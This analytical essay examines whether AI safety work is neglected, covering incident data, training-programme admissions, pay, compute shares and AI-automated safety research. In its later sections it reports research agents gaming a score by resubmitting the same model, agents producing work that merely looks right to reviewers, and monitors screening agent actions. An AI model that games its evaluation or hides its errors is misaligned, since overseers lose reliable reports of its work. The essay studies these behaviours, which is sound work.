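OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Tighter limits are reasonable in a first phase, but access and staffing are partly interchangeable. An auditor who could learn in a ten-minute chat that a test was rushed may need weeks to find that out from the data, or may never find out, so sending 12 people instead of six wouldn't fully make up for the limited access.

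### Incident counts and self-ratings

Another approach is to measure results instead of staff. If enough capable people are doing preparedness work, fewer things should go wrong, and organisations should handle problems better when they occur. Two figures from Stanford HAI suggest the opposite. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Over the same period, the share of organisations that rated their own response to AI incidents as "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%.

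Recorded incidents rose 55%, but the database doesn't measure how much people use AI. If use doubled over the same year, incidents per use fell by 22%. Human editors also choose the entries, largely from English-language reports of prominent cases, so the total depends on what journalists cover and how much time the editors have. An OECD monitor that automatically collects news reports in many languages recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the database recorded in all of 2025.

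Many of the incidents have little to do with the staff of frontier developers. Stanford HAI's examples include criminals who impersonated a Chinese actor with fake videos and others who cloned the website of a bankrupt fabric shop. A developer could triple its preparedness team without affecting either. Stanford HAI also cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which praised Hitler after an update relaxed its filters, and this example is much more relevant to developers' staffing.

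Hiring more safety staff can increase the number of recorded incidents. A company that reported no incidents because nobody was watching its agents may discover dozens after it hires 20 people to read their logs. A rise in recorded incidents straight after a company expands its monitoring is therefore weak evidence that safety is getting worse.

The self-ratings come from a survey of business leaders that Stanford HAI ran with the consulting firm McKinsey. The survey covers organisations that use AI, most of which don't develop frontier models, and it leaves out China. The share of organisations that reported any AI incident was 8% in both years.

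If only organisations that had an incident rated their response, the sample is small. If each year's survey had covered a hypothetical 1,000 organisations, 80 would have had an incident, and the number rating their response "excellent" would have fallen from 22 to 14. A difference of eight could easily be chance, especially since the two surveys may have reached different organisations. The combined share for "excellent" and "good" fell much further, from 67% to 42%, which is less likely to be chance.

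Even a real fall in confidence wouldn't prove that responses got worse. Of the organisations that had incidents, half had three to five in 2025, up from 30% the year before. People who have dealt with several incidents may have learned what a good response looks like and begun to rate their own more strictly.

In the same survey, gaps in knowledge and training were the most common obstacle to responsible AI measures, cited by 59% in 2025, up from 51%. Budget or other resource constraints came second, at 48%. This fits the funders' view that skilled people are scarcer than money, although a bank that struggles to train staff in AI policy has a different problem from a laboratory that can't find a head of preparedness.

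Stanford HAI also states that AI governance roles "grew 17%" in 2025, but its chart shows that the share of organisations giving the main responsibility for AI governance to a dedicated role rose from 14% to 17%. That rise doesn't necessarily mean more jobs, because an organisation can create a dedicated role by giving an existing employee a new title.

### What would show a shortage

Under the adequacy test, broken commitments that would suggest neglect include safety reviews waived because nobody was free to do them, alerts that no one read, and approved posts left empty for a year. Finishing reviews on time, checking every serious alert and filling posts quickly would be evidence against neglect, even at a company with a small safety team.

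A company may skip a safety test for reasons other than a shortage of staff. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had not tested how dangerous its GPT-5.5 model could become after extra training on hazardous tasks. It explained that outsiders can't retrain a model whose inner workings it keeps private. It had run such tests on a model it released openly. People may disagree with that decision, but it doesn't show that OpenAI lacked testers.

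A fall in the number of missed commitments could mean that companies have better staffing, or that they have promised less. The institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds.

The institute's question about full-time equivalents would be enough for the share and growth tests if companies answered it every year and also reported the size of their research staff. On the growth test, a safety team that grew more slowly than the rest of research would suggest neglect, though a company that renamed other teams as safety teams could make its safety team appear to keep pace.

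## From university to a job in AI safety

Developers and governments need recruits to expand their safety teams, and most newcomers need years to prepare. A student might take a first course, go on to a doctorate or a training programme, find a paid job, and then stay in the field or leave. Training programmes publish good figures on how many people apply, but much weaker ones on what their graduates do afterwards.

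*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of work published by April 2026 on hiring in the field, warns that the only sources on many points are outdated or unreliable. Most of the figures also come from the programmes, which use them to attract applicants and donors.

### First courses and student groups

BlueDot Impact, whose online courses take 25 to 40 hours, has more than 10,000 alumni. It reports 400 participants in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, so more than half of its alumni took a course after 2024. Some people then attend a bootcamp. ML4Good runs eight-day residential bootcamps, and a safety group in Oxford scheduled a two-week bootcamp for summer 2026, according to PulseAugur's *AI Safety Bootcamp Oxford offers technical and generalist tracks*.

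No one seems to have counted the university courses on AI safety, or the students who take them or join campus safety groups. Such a count would be a poor guide to future staff, because a student can take one course out of curiosity. It would be more useful to know how many people who finish a first course apply for a safety job or a longer programme within a year.

BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, which is the closest figure it gives to the share who get AI safety jobs. Applied to all 10,000 alumni, that would be 2,500 people, more than twice McAleese's count of the whole field in 2025. So either "impactful roles" includes many jobs outside AI safety, or the 25% covers only some of the graduates.

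### Doctorates

The number of new safety PhDs depends mainly on the number of supervisors and on funding that lasts long enough. If 50 professors each supervise four students on safety topics and a doctorate takes five years, they produce 40 new PhDs a year. Hiring another 50 professors would double that number, but only after five years. One-year grants, like those DARPA and the National Science Foundation are offering university teams, are too short to support a student through a doctorate.

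Nobody seems to publish the number of safety supervisors or funded doctoral places. Longterm Wiki's unsigned *Field Building Analysis*, a weak source, mentions a growing number of PhD programmes with an explicit safety focus but doesn't count them. In computing as a whole, American and Canadian departments admitted fewer doctoral students in 2025 although applications had risen, so the limit there is the number of places.

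Counting safety theses would also miss people who switch fields during or after a doctorate. ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine learning for safety work, had 26 graduates in June 2026. Twelve had a PhD or were working towards one. According to ARENA, their subjects included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics.

### Competition for training places

MATS is a fellowship that pairs each trainee with an experienced researcher for about three months. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the most detailed admissions figures of any programme.

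| Programme | Applications | Offers | Applications per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 17 |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 571 | 35 | 16 |
| ARENA, January–February 2026 | about 370 | 34 | 11 |

ARENA's summary gives 30 offers for its May course, but 35 fits its other figures, since eight people couldn't attend and 27 started.

Interest is growing quickly. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows completed applications rising from 1,184 for the summer 2024 cohort to 2,210 for summer 2026. But 569 of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, and many probably applied to ARENA or other programmes too, so adding the programmes' totals together would count the same people several times.

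An acceptance rate of 6% is much higher than the rate for many ordinary jobs. Gem (2026), a recruitment software company, reports that 0.2% of applications for engineering jobs, or one in 500, lead to a hire. Korn Ferry's *The Chase for the Wrong Jobs* gives 65 applicants per opening in technology. These figures differ almost eightfold, so neither is a precise baseline, but both show that it is normal for a job to attract many applications.

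A better measure is the number of applicants who look good enough to test. At MATS, 519 people reached a work test or interview with at least one research group. That is about four people for every offer, compared with 17 if all applicants are counted.

MATS says it used scores from a language model to cut the applicant pool to a number its mentors could review. This step removed 1,187 people, more than any other step, and some of them might have made good fellows. According to MATS (2026), application data explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A coding test that strongly predicted who got in didn't predict those ratings at all. But mentors only rate people who were admitted, and any test will look less useful than it is when everyone being compared is fairly strong.

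Some programmes publish less about admissions. SPAR, a part-time remote programme, grew from 46 mentored projects in spring 2025 to more than 130 a year later. Its organisers have mentioned 1,500 applications, but it is unclear for which round. GovAI, a policy research institute, had a record 74 people in its three-month fellowships in 2025. Anthropic's four-month fellowship began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people and has since taken more than 200, but Anthropic doesn't say how many applied.

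### What graduates do next

MATS advertises that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. According to another MATS announcement, this figure covers alumni who finished before 2025, so it leaves out the recent, larger cohorts.

Surveys of graduates can mislead because people with good news are more likely to answer. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of respondents worked on alignment, but only 72 of the 157 eligible alumni (46%) replied. About 56 alumni were therefore known to work on alignment. The true share was between 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply worked on alignment, and 90%, if all of them did. MATS treats its 2025 survey as an upper bound for the same reason. The written summary of that survey also gives lower employment figures than its table, so neither set of figures is reliable.

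Anthropic's figures should be more complete, since a company knows whom it hired. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined Anthropic to work full-time on safety, and others found safety jobs elsewhere. If 200 people had finished, that would be at least 70 recruits from one programme in under two years. McAleese's 2025 estimate of 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic is therefore almost certainly too low now, even if some of the 70 have left.

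The share of Anthropic's fellows who publish research may have fallen as the programme grew. In January 2026 Anthropic said that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. The current figure for fellows with published work is over 65%, though recent fellows have had less time to publish.

Both surveys in the ARENA reports took place on the last day of the course, so they don't show who eventually found work. At the end of the June course, six of the 26 graduates had full-time safety jobs lined up, all accepted before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of attending. At the end of the previous course, four of 29 were in hiring processes and 24 were applying for jobs or planning to.

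### The missing comparison group

Even a complete survey wouldn't show how many careers a programme had changed. People who already want to work on safety choose to apply (self-selection), and programmes then pick the applicants most likely to do so. ARENA says this likelihood is one of its two main selection criteria. Eight of its 26 graduates in June came from safety jobs or fellowships. Many would have entered or stayed in the field without the course.

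Training programmes sometimes ask participants what they would have done instead. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS found that 24% of its fellows might have done alignment research on their own and 21% might have worked at a technology company outside alignment. Longterm Wiki reports that 123 of the 342 alumni of BlueDot's 2022 course worked full-time on AI safety, but that only an estimated 20 of those 123, about one in six, would not have been doing so without the course.

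These answers are guesses about what people would have done had they not attended. A comparison with similar people who didn't attend would be better, and MATS already has two groups it could compare. Its research groups ranked 189 applicants for summer 2026, of whom 126 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list. Suppose that two years later 75% of the first group and 50% of the second work on safety. The programme's effect would then be about 25 percentage points, not the 75% that an alumni survey would show.

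The groups differ because the higher-ranked applicants got the offers. Drawing lots among borderline applicants would remove that problem. This would do little harm to selection if mentors can't tell those applicants apart, as the weak link between applications and ratings suggests.

### What happens to 1,000 applicants

The table follows 1,000 applicants to a programme like MATS. The admissions figures use the rates for summer 2026. The last three rows are based on the assumptions that 95% of people with offers finish, 75% of those find a safety job within a year, and 10% of those leave the field within two years of applying.

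| Stage | People left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 1,000 | – |
| Pass the first screen | 904 | 96 |
| Reach the mentors' review | 365 | 539 |
| Make a mentor's ranked list | 86 | 279 |
| Get an offer | 57 | 29 |
| Finish the programme | 54 | 3 |
| Find a safety job | 41 | 13 |
| Still work on safety after two years | 37 | 4 |

The cut before the mentors' review removes more people than all the other stages combined. But many of the 943 people without offers aren't lost to the field. If 5% of them find safety work by another route, that adds 47 people, more than the programme itself produced, and brings the total to 84. The total would be 56 at 2% and 131 at 10%. No programme publishes this percentage, although it affects the total more than any of the assumptions about graduates.

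The stage that loses the most people also isn't necessarily the one that holds the field back. Doubling the number of places would raise the number of graduates in safety work from 37 to 73 if the same percentage still found jobs. If employers had only 41 jobs for them, the number would stay at 37, and the extra graduates would only increase competition.

The last row is the least certain because we have hardly any data on how long people stay. MATS's figure for alumni who finished before 2025 comes closest, but it doesn't separate people who left from people who never started. To measure departures, someone would have to follow everyone who took a first safety job in a given year and check annually where they work.

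### Pay, and moves into capabilities work

Pay seems to depend at least as much on the employer as on whether the work is in safety or capabilities. MATS pays its fellows $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. Anthropic pays $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, for similar safety research. Longterm Wiki estimates that frontier developers pay two to five times academic salaries. For senior safety posts, OpenAI offered over $500,000 for its head of preparedness, and a job running the Anthropic fellowship was advertised at $210,000 to $425,000.

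A researcher at a nonprofit can get a large raise by joining a company's safety team, without doing any capabilities work. Such moves take experienced people away from nonprofits and universities but don't shrink the safety field. No public figures show whether a developer pays its capabilities researchers more than its safety researchers of equal experience.

Low pay doesn't seem to put many people off at entry level. On the advice of alumni, MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour before the winter 2023–24 programme, and it has had no trouble attracting applicants since.

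Some people worry that safety programmes train staff for the capabilities teams whose work makes safety more urgent. The skills overlap a lot. For instance, ARENA teaches reinforcement learning, which developers also use to make models more capable. A graduate who can't find a safety job may well take a capabilities job.

The direct evidence suggests that few MATS alumni go on to work on AI capabilities. In MATS's 2024 survey, three alumni, about 4% of respondents, described their work that way. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third was helping start-ups that aim to improve safety. The true share could be higher, since alumni who have left safety may be less willing to answer.

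For a high estimate, suppose that MATS's figure of 80% in safety work holds for all of its first 446 fellows and that everyone else went into capabilities. That would put 89 people in capabilities, compared with 18 if the share is 4%. The estimate of 89 is surely too high, because the remaining 20% must include students and people in unrelated jobs. Even so, 89 people would add less than 1% to the hypothetical total of 10,000 capabilities researchers used earlier, while technical safety would lose the equivalent of 15% of its 2025 workforce. On headcount alone, these departures harm safety more by taking people away than by strengthening capabilities. That could be wrong if the people who leave are exceptionally good, since a few researchers can greatly affect a training run.

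People also move in the other direction. Software engineers who wanted to switch to safety made up a large part of ARENA's January course, and Anthropic has moved some of its product engineers to security and related work.

Training in AI safety is becoming harder to distinguish from training in general AI research. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists separate tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine learning systems, alongside safety and security. Anthropic used to describe the programme's purpose as accelerating AI safety research, but the later description in the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* is to "foster AI research and engineering talent". Counting every Anthropic fellow as a safety trainee will now overstate the supply of safety researchers.

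### What employers say they lack

Employers mostly ask for experience. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones, so they hire only a few very strong candidates. MATS adds that AI tools are making this worse, because a new recruit now has to contribute something the tools can't.

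BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that technical, policy and communications employers similarly struggle to find people who can lead work without much supervision. In engineering, that means people who can make sound design decisions about complex systems.

There may be too few places for policy staff to train. MATS made offers to 17 of the 445 people who chose its policy and strategy track (3.8%), compared with 107 of the 1,683 who chose the empirical track (6.4%). People could choose several tracks, so the comparison is rough. After its interviews, MATS proposed, among other things, placing trainees directly in policy organisations.

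Longterm Wiki argues that training programmes concentrate too much on researchers and neglect operations, management and communications. Programmes have started to respond. MATS added a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field, and the Oxford bootcamp added one for non-research roles.

These surveys are small, and the same people may have answered several of them. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) drew on the views of 38 leaders of existing organisations. Large funders describe a shortage of organisations, and such surveys can't capture the jobs that new ones would create.

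### Too few jobs, people or mentors?

Three kinds of data would help locate the constraint. Many qualified applicants per job would suggest too few jobs, or too little money to pay for them. Jobs that stay unfilled for months would suggest too few qualified people. Many learners per supervisor would suggest too few mentors.

The evidence on applicants per post is mostly anecdotal. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) writes that each new job on the 80,000 Hours board seems to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials, and asks how the field can then be short of staff. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* says that employers can take just the top 1%, and suggests that they recruit jointly or share lists of candidates who have already passed their tests.

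Applicants who see too few jobs and employers who see too little talent could both be right, because the underlying problem could be a shortage of supervisors. Suppose 300 people apply for a research post. Ten could do the job with a year of close supervision, and one more could do it alone. An employer with a supervisor available could hire any of these people, but an employer without one could hire only the person who can work alone, whom every other employer also wants.

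A rough comparison of training places with job openings also suggests that the number of trainees isn't the main problem. If MATS runs three cohorts of 100 people each year, it has 300 places. Anthropic adds about 120, GovAI 74 and ARENA 55, for a total of about 550 a year. If the field's 1,100 full-time equivalents grow by 25% a year and 10% leave, employers have about 385 posts to fill. The real gap is smaller, since some people attend two or three programmes and McAleese's total of 1,100 misses many jobs. But experienced people from other fields will take some of the 385 posts, and few of the rest suit someone with three months of research experience.

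The ratio of learners to mentors overstates how easily the field can manage new employees. MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors in the winter of 2023–24, or about three fellows per mentor. MATS's *Summer 2026* gives 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. SPAR has also found mentors fast enough to nearly triple its projects in a year. But SPAR asks mentors for only two to ten hours a week, and accepts people with about as much experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow. Guiding a three-month project takes far less time and experience than managing a new employee for years.

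That second kind of supervision limits how fast the field can grow. If each senior researcher can train two juniors at a time, and each junior needs four years to become senior, the number of senior researchers can triple in four years, or grow 32% a year. If each can train only one, the number can double in four years, or grow 19% a year. Departures lower both rates. These figures are invented, but they show that raising the number of juniors each senior can train may matter more than recruiting more beginners.

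Vacancy records would settle much of this. Employers could publish how many applicants passed the work test for each post, how long the post stayed open, and why any post went unfilled. Safety would look neglected on the adequacy test if posts for essential work stayed empty for months, or if employers turned away people who had passed the work test because nobody could pay or supervise them. It would look less neglected if posts filled quickly and few qualified applicants were left without one.

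A training programme's rejection rate rises whenever the programme becomes more popular, so a high rate doesn't show whether safety work is neglected. On the growth test, the intake figures are weak evidence against neglect. MATS cohorts grew about 29% a year between early 2024 and summer 2026, compared with about 10% for new AI PhDs. If the number of programme graduates who start safety jobs each year had grown as fast, that would be stronger evidence, but the programmes' reports don't include that number.

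## Computing power and research done by AI systems

Counting researchers measures research effort well only if each researcher does a similar amount of work. That was roughly true when people wrote all the code and ran all the experiments, but AI agents now do part of both. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026, or nearly six for every employee.

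A team's output therefore depends on how much computing power it may use and how much of its work agents can do, as well as on its size. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast, the whole team becomes 1/(1 − f + f/s) times as fast, a formula known as Amdahl's law. For example, if AI makes 40% of the work eight times as fast, the team becomes only 1.54 times as fast, because the other 60% takes as long as before. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has reached this limit and that human code review is now the slowest step.

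Anthropic's other figures fit this pattern. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping, on average, eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026. Yet in August the company did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The speed-up is hard to measure, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites research showing that it is difficult to get calibrated answers about it from staff surveys.

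### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It dissolved the team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between, but its leaders routinely refused the team's requests. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

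All six sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn. But Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. The sixth said the problem had existed from the start.

The wording made the pledge hard to check. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the total as the company bought more. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, used 50 in the first year and doubled its use every year. It would use 750 units over four years, and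 the promised 20 would be 2.7% of them.

daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later investigation by the *New Yorker*, which found that the team got 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power. That is far below 20%, though a company that planned to deliver most of the total in the fourth year could have started at the same level. OpenAI later described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety, not to the Superalignment team, which would let it count other teams' work.

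The team had about 25 people at the end, and its headcount would have been the same whether it had 20% of the computing power or 1%. Under the adequacy test, a safety team that can't run its experiments is evidence of neglect even if every post is filled.

### Safety's share of computing power in 2026

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that safety work used about 6% of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July. In research that AI drove, safety's share was about 12%. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Anthropic called these figures conservative because, when computing advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that computing as capability work.

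In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the same 6% to 12% "safety monitoring", while the other two reports call it safety work. Safety monitoring would be narrower than safety work and would leave alignment research in the rest of the total.

Comparisons of safety spending that leave out computing power could miss a large part of it. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. If half of that went to research, which is a guess, then 6% of that half is $270 million in six months, or $540 million a year. That is nearly as much as the main philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2025, and three times the higher estimate of what four companies pay their technical safety staff.

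However, one week is a small sample. If a safety team had finished a large experiment on 12 July, the share would have been lower for reasons unrelated to priorities.

### How much research AI already leads

Anthropic also measured how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". It used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which counts as leading, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work had reached AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5.

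Anthropic got these numbers by having its own models rate internal work records, including Slack messages. The ratings might be wrong about how much help an agent needed, and much supervision may not be recorded. The index also measures the share of work that agents lead, not its value, so agents could lead the easiest quarter while people still make every decision that matters. It covers safety and capabilities research together, so it doesn't show which gained more.

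The company's monitoring shows how much automation can change staffing needs. In August, automated monitors checked more than a billion agent decisions before the agents could act on them, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which go to a person. If each of those 50 took four hours to investigate, five people could handle them all.

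### Automated researchers with a score to raise

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents can train a known fault out of a model, which is a common type of safety research. The ten faults included deception, helping with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Two of the three researchers were affiliated with Anthropic.

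For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method, describe it in writing before seeing any results, and train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator then scored the model, and the agents shared their code and scores.

The score for each benchmark was the part of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

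(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 60% to 70% would close a quarter of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. The mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by working on only the easiest. The evaluator disqualified methods that significantly reduced performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

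The agents reduced all ten faults. The top method for each also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the agents didn't eliminate the faults. In extra runs on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% to 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. On the seven faults they chose, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour for each agent, a team of five cost $128 for that time, not counting the chips. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts.

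In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only these faults. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

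### Agents with an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a much less defined task. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one on controlling the personas of language models and the other on detecting when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models, and additional computing power to find an answer and write a paper. One of the original authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

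The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help, but their judgment was poor. They tried sensible ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too quickly. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it.

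The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the result probably isn't specific to one model.

Both studies mainly used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so their results probably differ mostly because of the tasks. Agents in the first study had a score to raise and could try again every half hour, while those in the second had to decide what would count as an answer. A company that gives its safety team more agents may therefore get many more experiments but few new research directions. This makes people who can choose good questions more valuable, and employers already find them the hardest to hire.

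### What researchers outside the companies can afford

Nobody seems to publish how much computing power academic safety researchers can obtain, but these experiments suggest how much they need. Running five of Chen and colleagues' agents for 48 hours costs about $960, and 150 half-hour training runs take 75 hours on one chip. A university team with one of the $1.5 million grants from DARPA and the National Science Foundation could afford many such projects, or several like Kirgis and colleagues'.

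Outside researchers can't buy access to unreleased models, however. An academic could repeat the work on small open models, but only Anthropic can decide who trains an early version of Opus 4.8. Outside researchers also can't easily find out whether a method that works on a small model still works on a frontier developer's next model.

### Will capabilities research speed up first?

Some safety researchers expect agents to help capabilities research more than safety research, because capabilities results are easier to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) makes this argument in detail. A developer who wants a model to be better at mathematics can train it, test it, change the training and try again. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a model would act badly when it could do serious harm, but nobody can safely put it in that position.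 The researcher has to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much they reveal.

AI agents improve quickly at work that a computer can check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that on a benchmark of reproducing the results of published papers, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the benchmark fifteen months later.

Bowkis and colleagues worry about false confidence even more than slow progress. Training on human approval teaches agents to produce work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain are the ones people are least likely to notice. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes. If five studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a model safe, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000 when their errors are independent, but it could be as high as 10% when they all depend on the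 same flawed test. Treating those five studies as independent would then greatly overstate the evidence.

One reply is that much safety work can be checked too, as Chen and colleagues' results show. For example, red-teamers can see whether an attack got past a safeguard. But Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only when agents work for days, which would make each experiment slow. They think alignment may then improve more slowly than capability.

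Capabilities research has obstacles of its own. If developers have to wait for a large training run to learn whether an idea works, adding agents won't make the run finish sooner. Some capabilities research also involves open questions like those Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed to answer, though Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of it does.

Anthropic's computing figures give some support to the replies. Safety accounted for 12% of the computing used in AI-driven research and 6% of the computing used in all research, so it relied on AI-driven research about twice as heavily as the company's research did on average. This is weak evidence because the figures cover only one week and measure how much computing the agents used rather than what they achieved.

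The argument is convincing for research on supervising systems more capable than people, but much less convincing for monitoring, red-teaming and training out known faults. Automation could therefore produce a lot more safety research while leaving the hardest problems nearly as neglected as before.

### Effective labour: a worked example

Effective labour is the number of people needed to produce the same output without AI. Suppose a company has 10 safety researchers and 100 capabilities researchers, and hires nobody.

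| Output per safety researcher | Output per capabilities researcher | Effective labour, safety and capabilities | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | ×1 | 10 and 100 | 10 to 1 | 90 |
| ×2 | ×2 | 20 and 200 | 10 to 1 | 180 |
| ×1.5 | ×3 | 15 and 300 | 20 to 1 | 285 |
| ×3 | ×2 | 30 and 200 | 6.7 to 1 | 170 |

The third row could come from Amdahl's law. If agents do their part of the work nine times as fast, and that part is 37.5% of safety work and 75% of capabilities work, output per person rises by factors of 1.5 and 3. Safety is still 9% of the headcount, but its share of effective labour falls from 9% to under 5%. To restore the original ratio, the company would have to double its safety team to 20.

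If a is the factor for safety and b the factor for capabilities, the ratio gets worse whenever b is larger than a. The gap, 100b − 10a, widens whenever b − 1 is more than a tenth of a − 1. This happens even in the last row, where safety researchers gain more from AI than capabilities researchers do. As with headcounts, the ratio is the better measure of neglect.

Computing power affects both factors, because agents can't help a team that isn't allowed to run them. If this company divided its research computing as Anthropic did in July, each safety researcher would have about 64% as much as each capabilities researcher.

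Effective labour is hard to measure because nobody knows what the same team would have produced without AI. The measure also counts misleading safety studies as output.

### What to record instead

Companies can measure what goes into research more easily than effective labour, and they already have most of the records.

| What to record | What would suggest neglect | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
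| Research computing power by purpose | Safety's share falls from year to year | A company can relabel projects |
| Agent hours by purpose | Safety's share falls from year to year | Agents can spend hours on useless work |
| Requests for computing power that managers refuse | Safety teams wait longer or hear "no" more often | Teams may stop asking |
| Hours people spend checking agents' work | Unchecked safety results pile up | Better tools can reduce the checking needed |

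Computing that serves both safety and capability needs its own category, so that readers can decide whether to count it as safety. Suppose 14% of Anthropic's research computing served both equally. Safety's share would still be 6% under the company's method, but 20% under a method that counted the shared computing as safety.

Agent hours also need some check on quality. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. The hours spent on those attempts would count as safety research although they produced nothing new.

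Refused requests would be the most direct evidence of a shortage. Anthropic's 6% is only a starting point for the growth test. If the company repeated the measurement over a longer period using the same rules, a falling share would suggest neglect, and a rising share would be evidence against it.

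## How much safety work would be enough

Safety research accounts for about 6% of the research computing at Anthropic and 8% of the papers at leading conferences. Neither figure is enough to establish a shortage, because a small share of the field can be enough to do the safety work needed.

Calling the present effort too small requires an estimate of how large it should be. People have tried asking AI researchers, proposing a fixed share of budgets, weighing costs against risks, borrowing standards from other hazardous industries and adding up the tasks to be done. The answers range from a few hundred people to several hundred thousand.

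### Asking AI researchers

In a December 2024 survey of researchers who publish in leading AI venues, 72% supported more or much more AI safety research, according to a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The research project AI Impacts ran the survey, its fourth since 2016, and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

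Support for giving safety a higher priority has grown. In 2016, 47% of respondents favored it. A separate survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found 68% support, and the 2023 edition of the AI Impacts survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), also found broad agreement.

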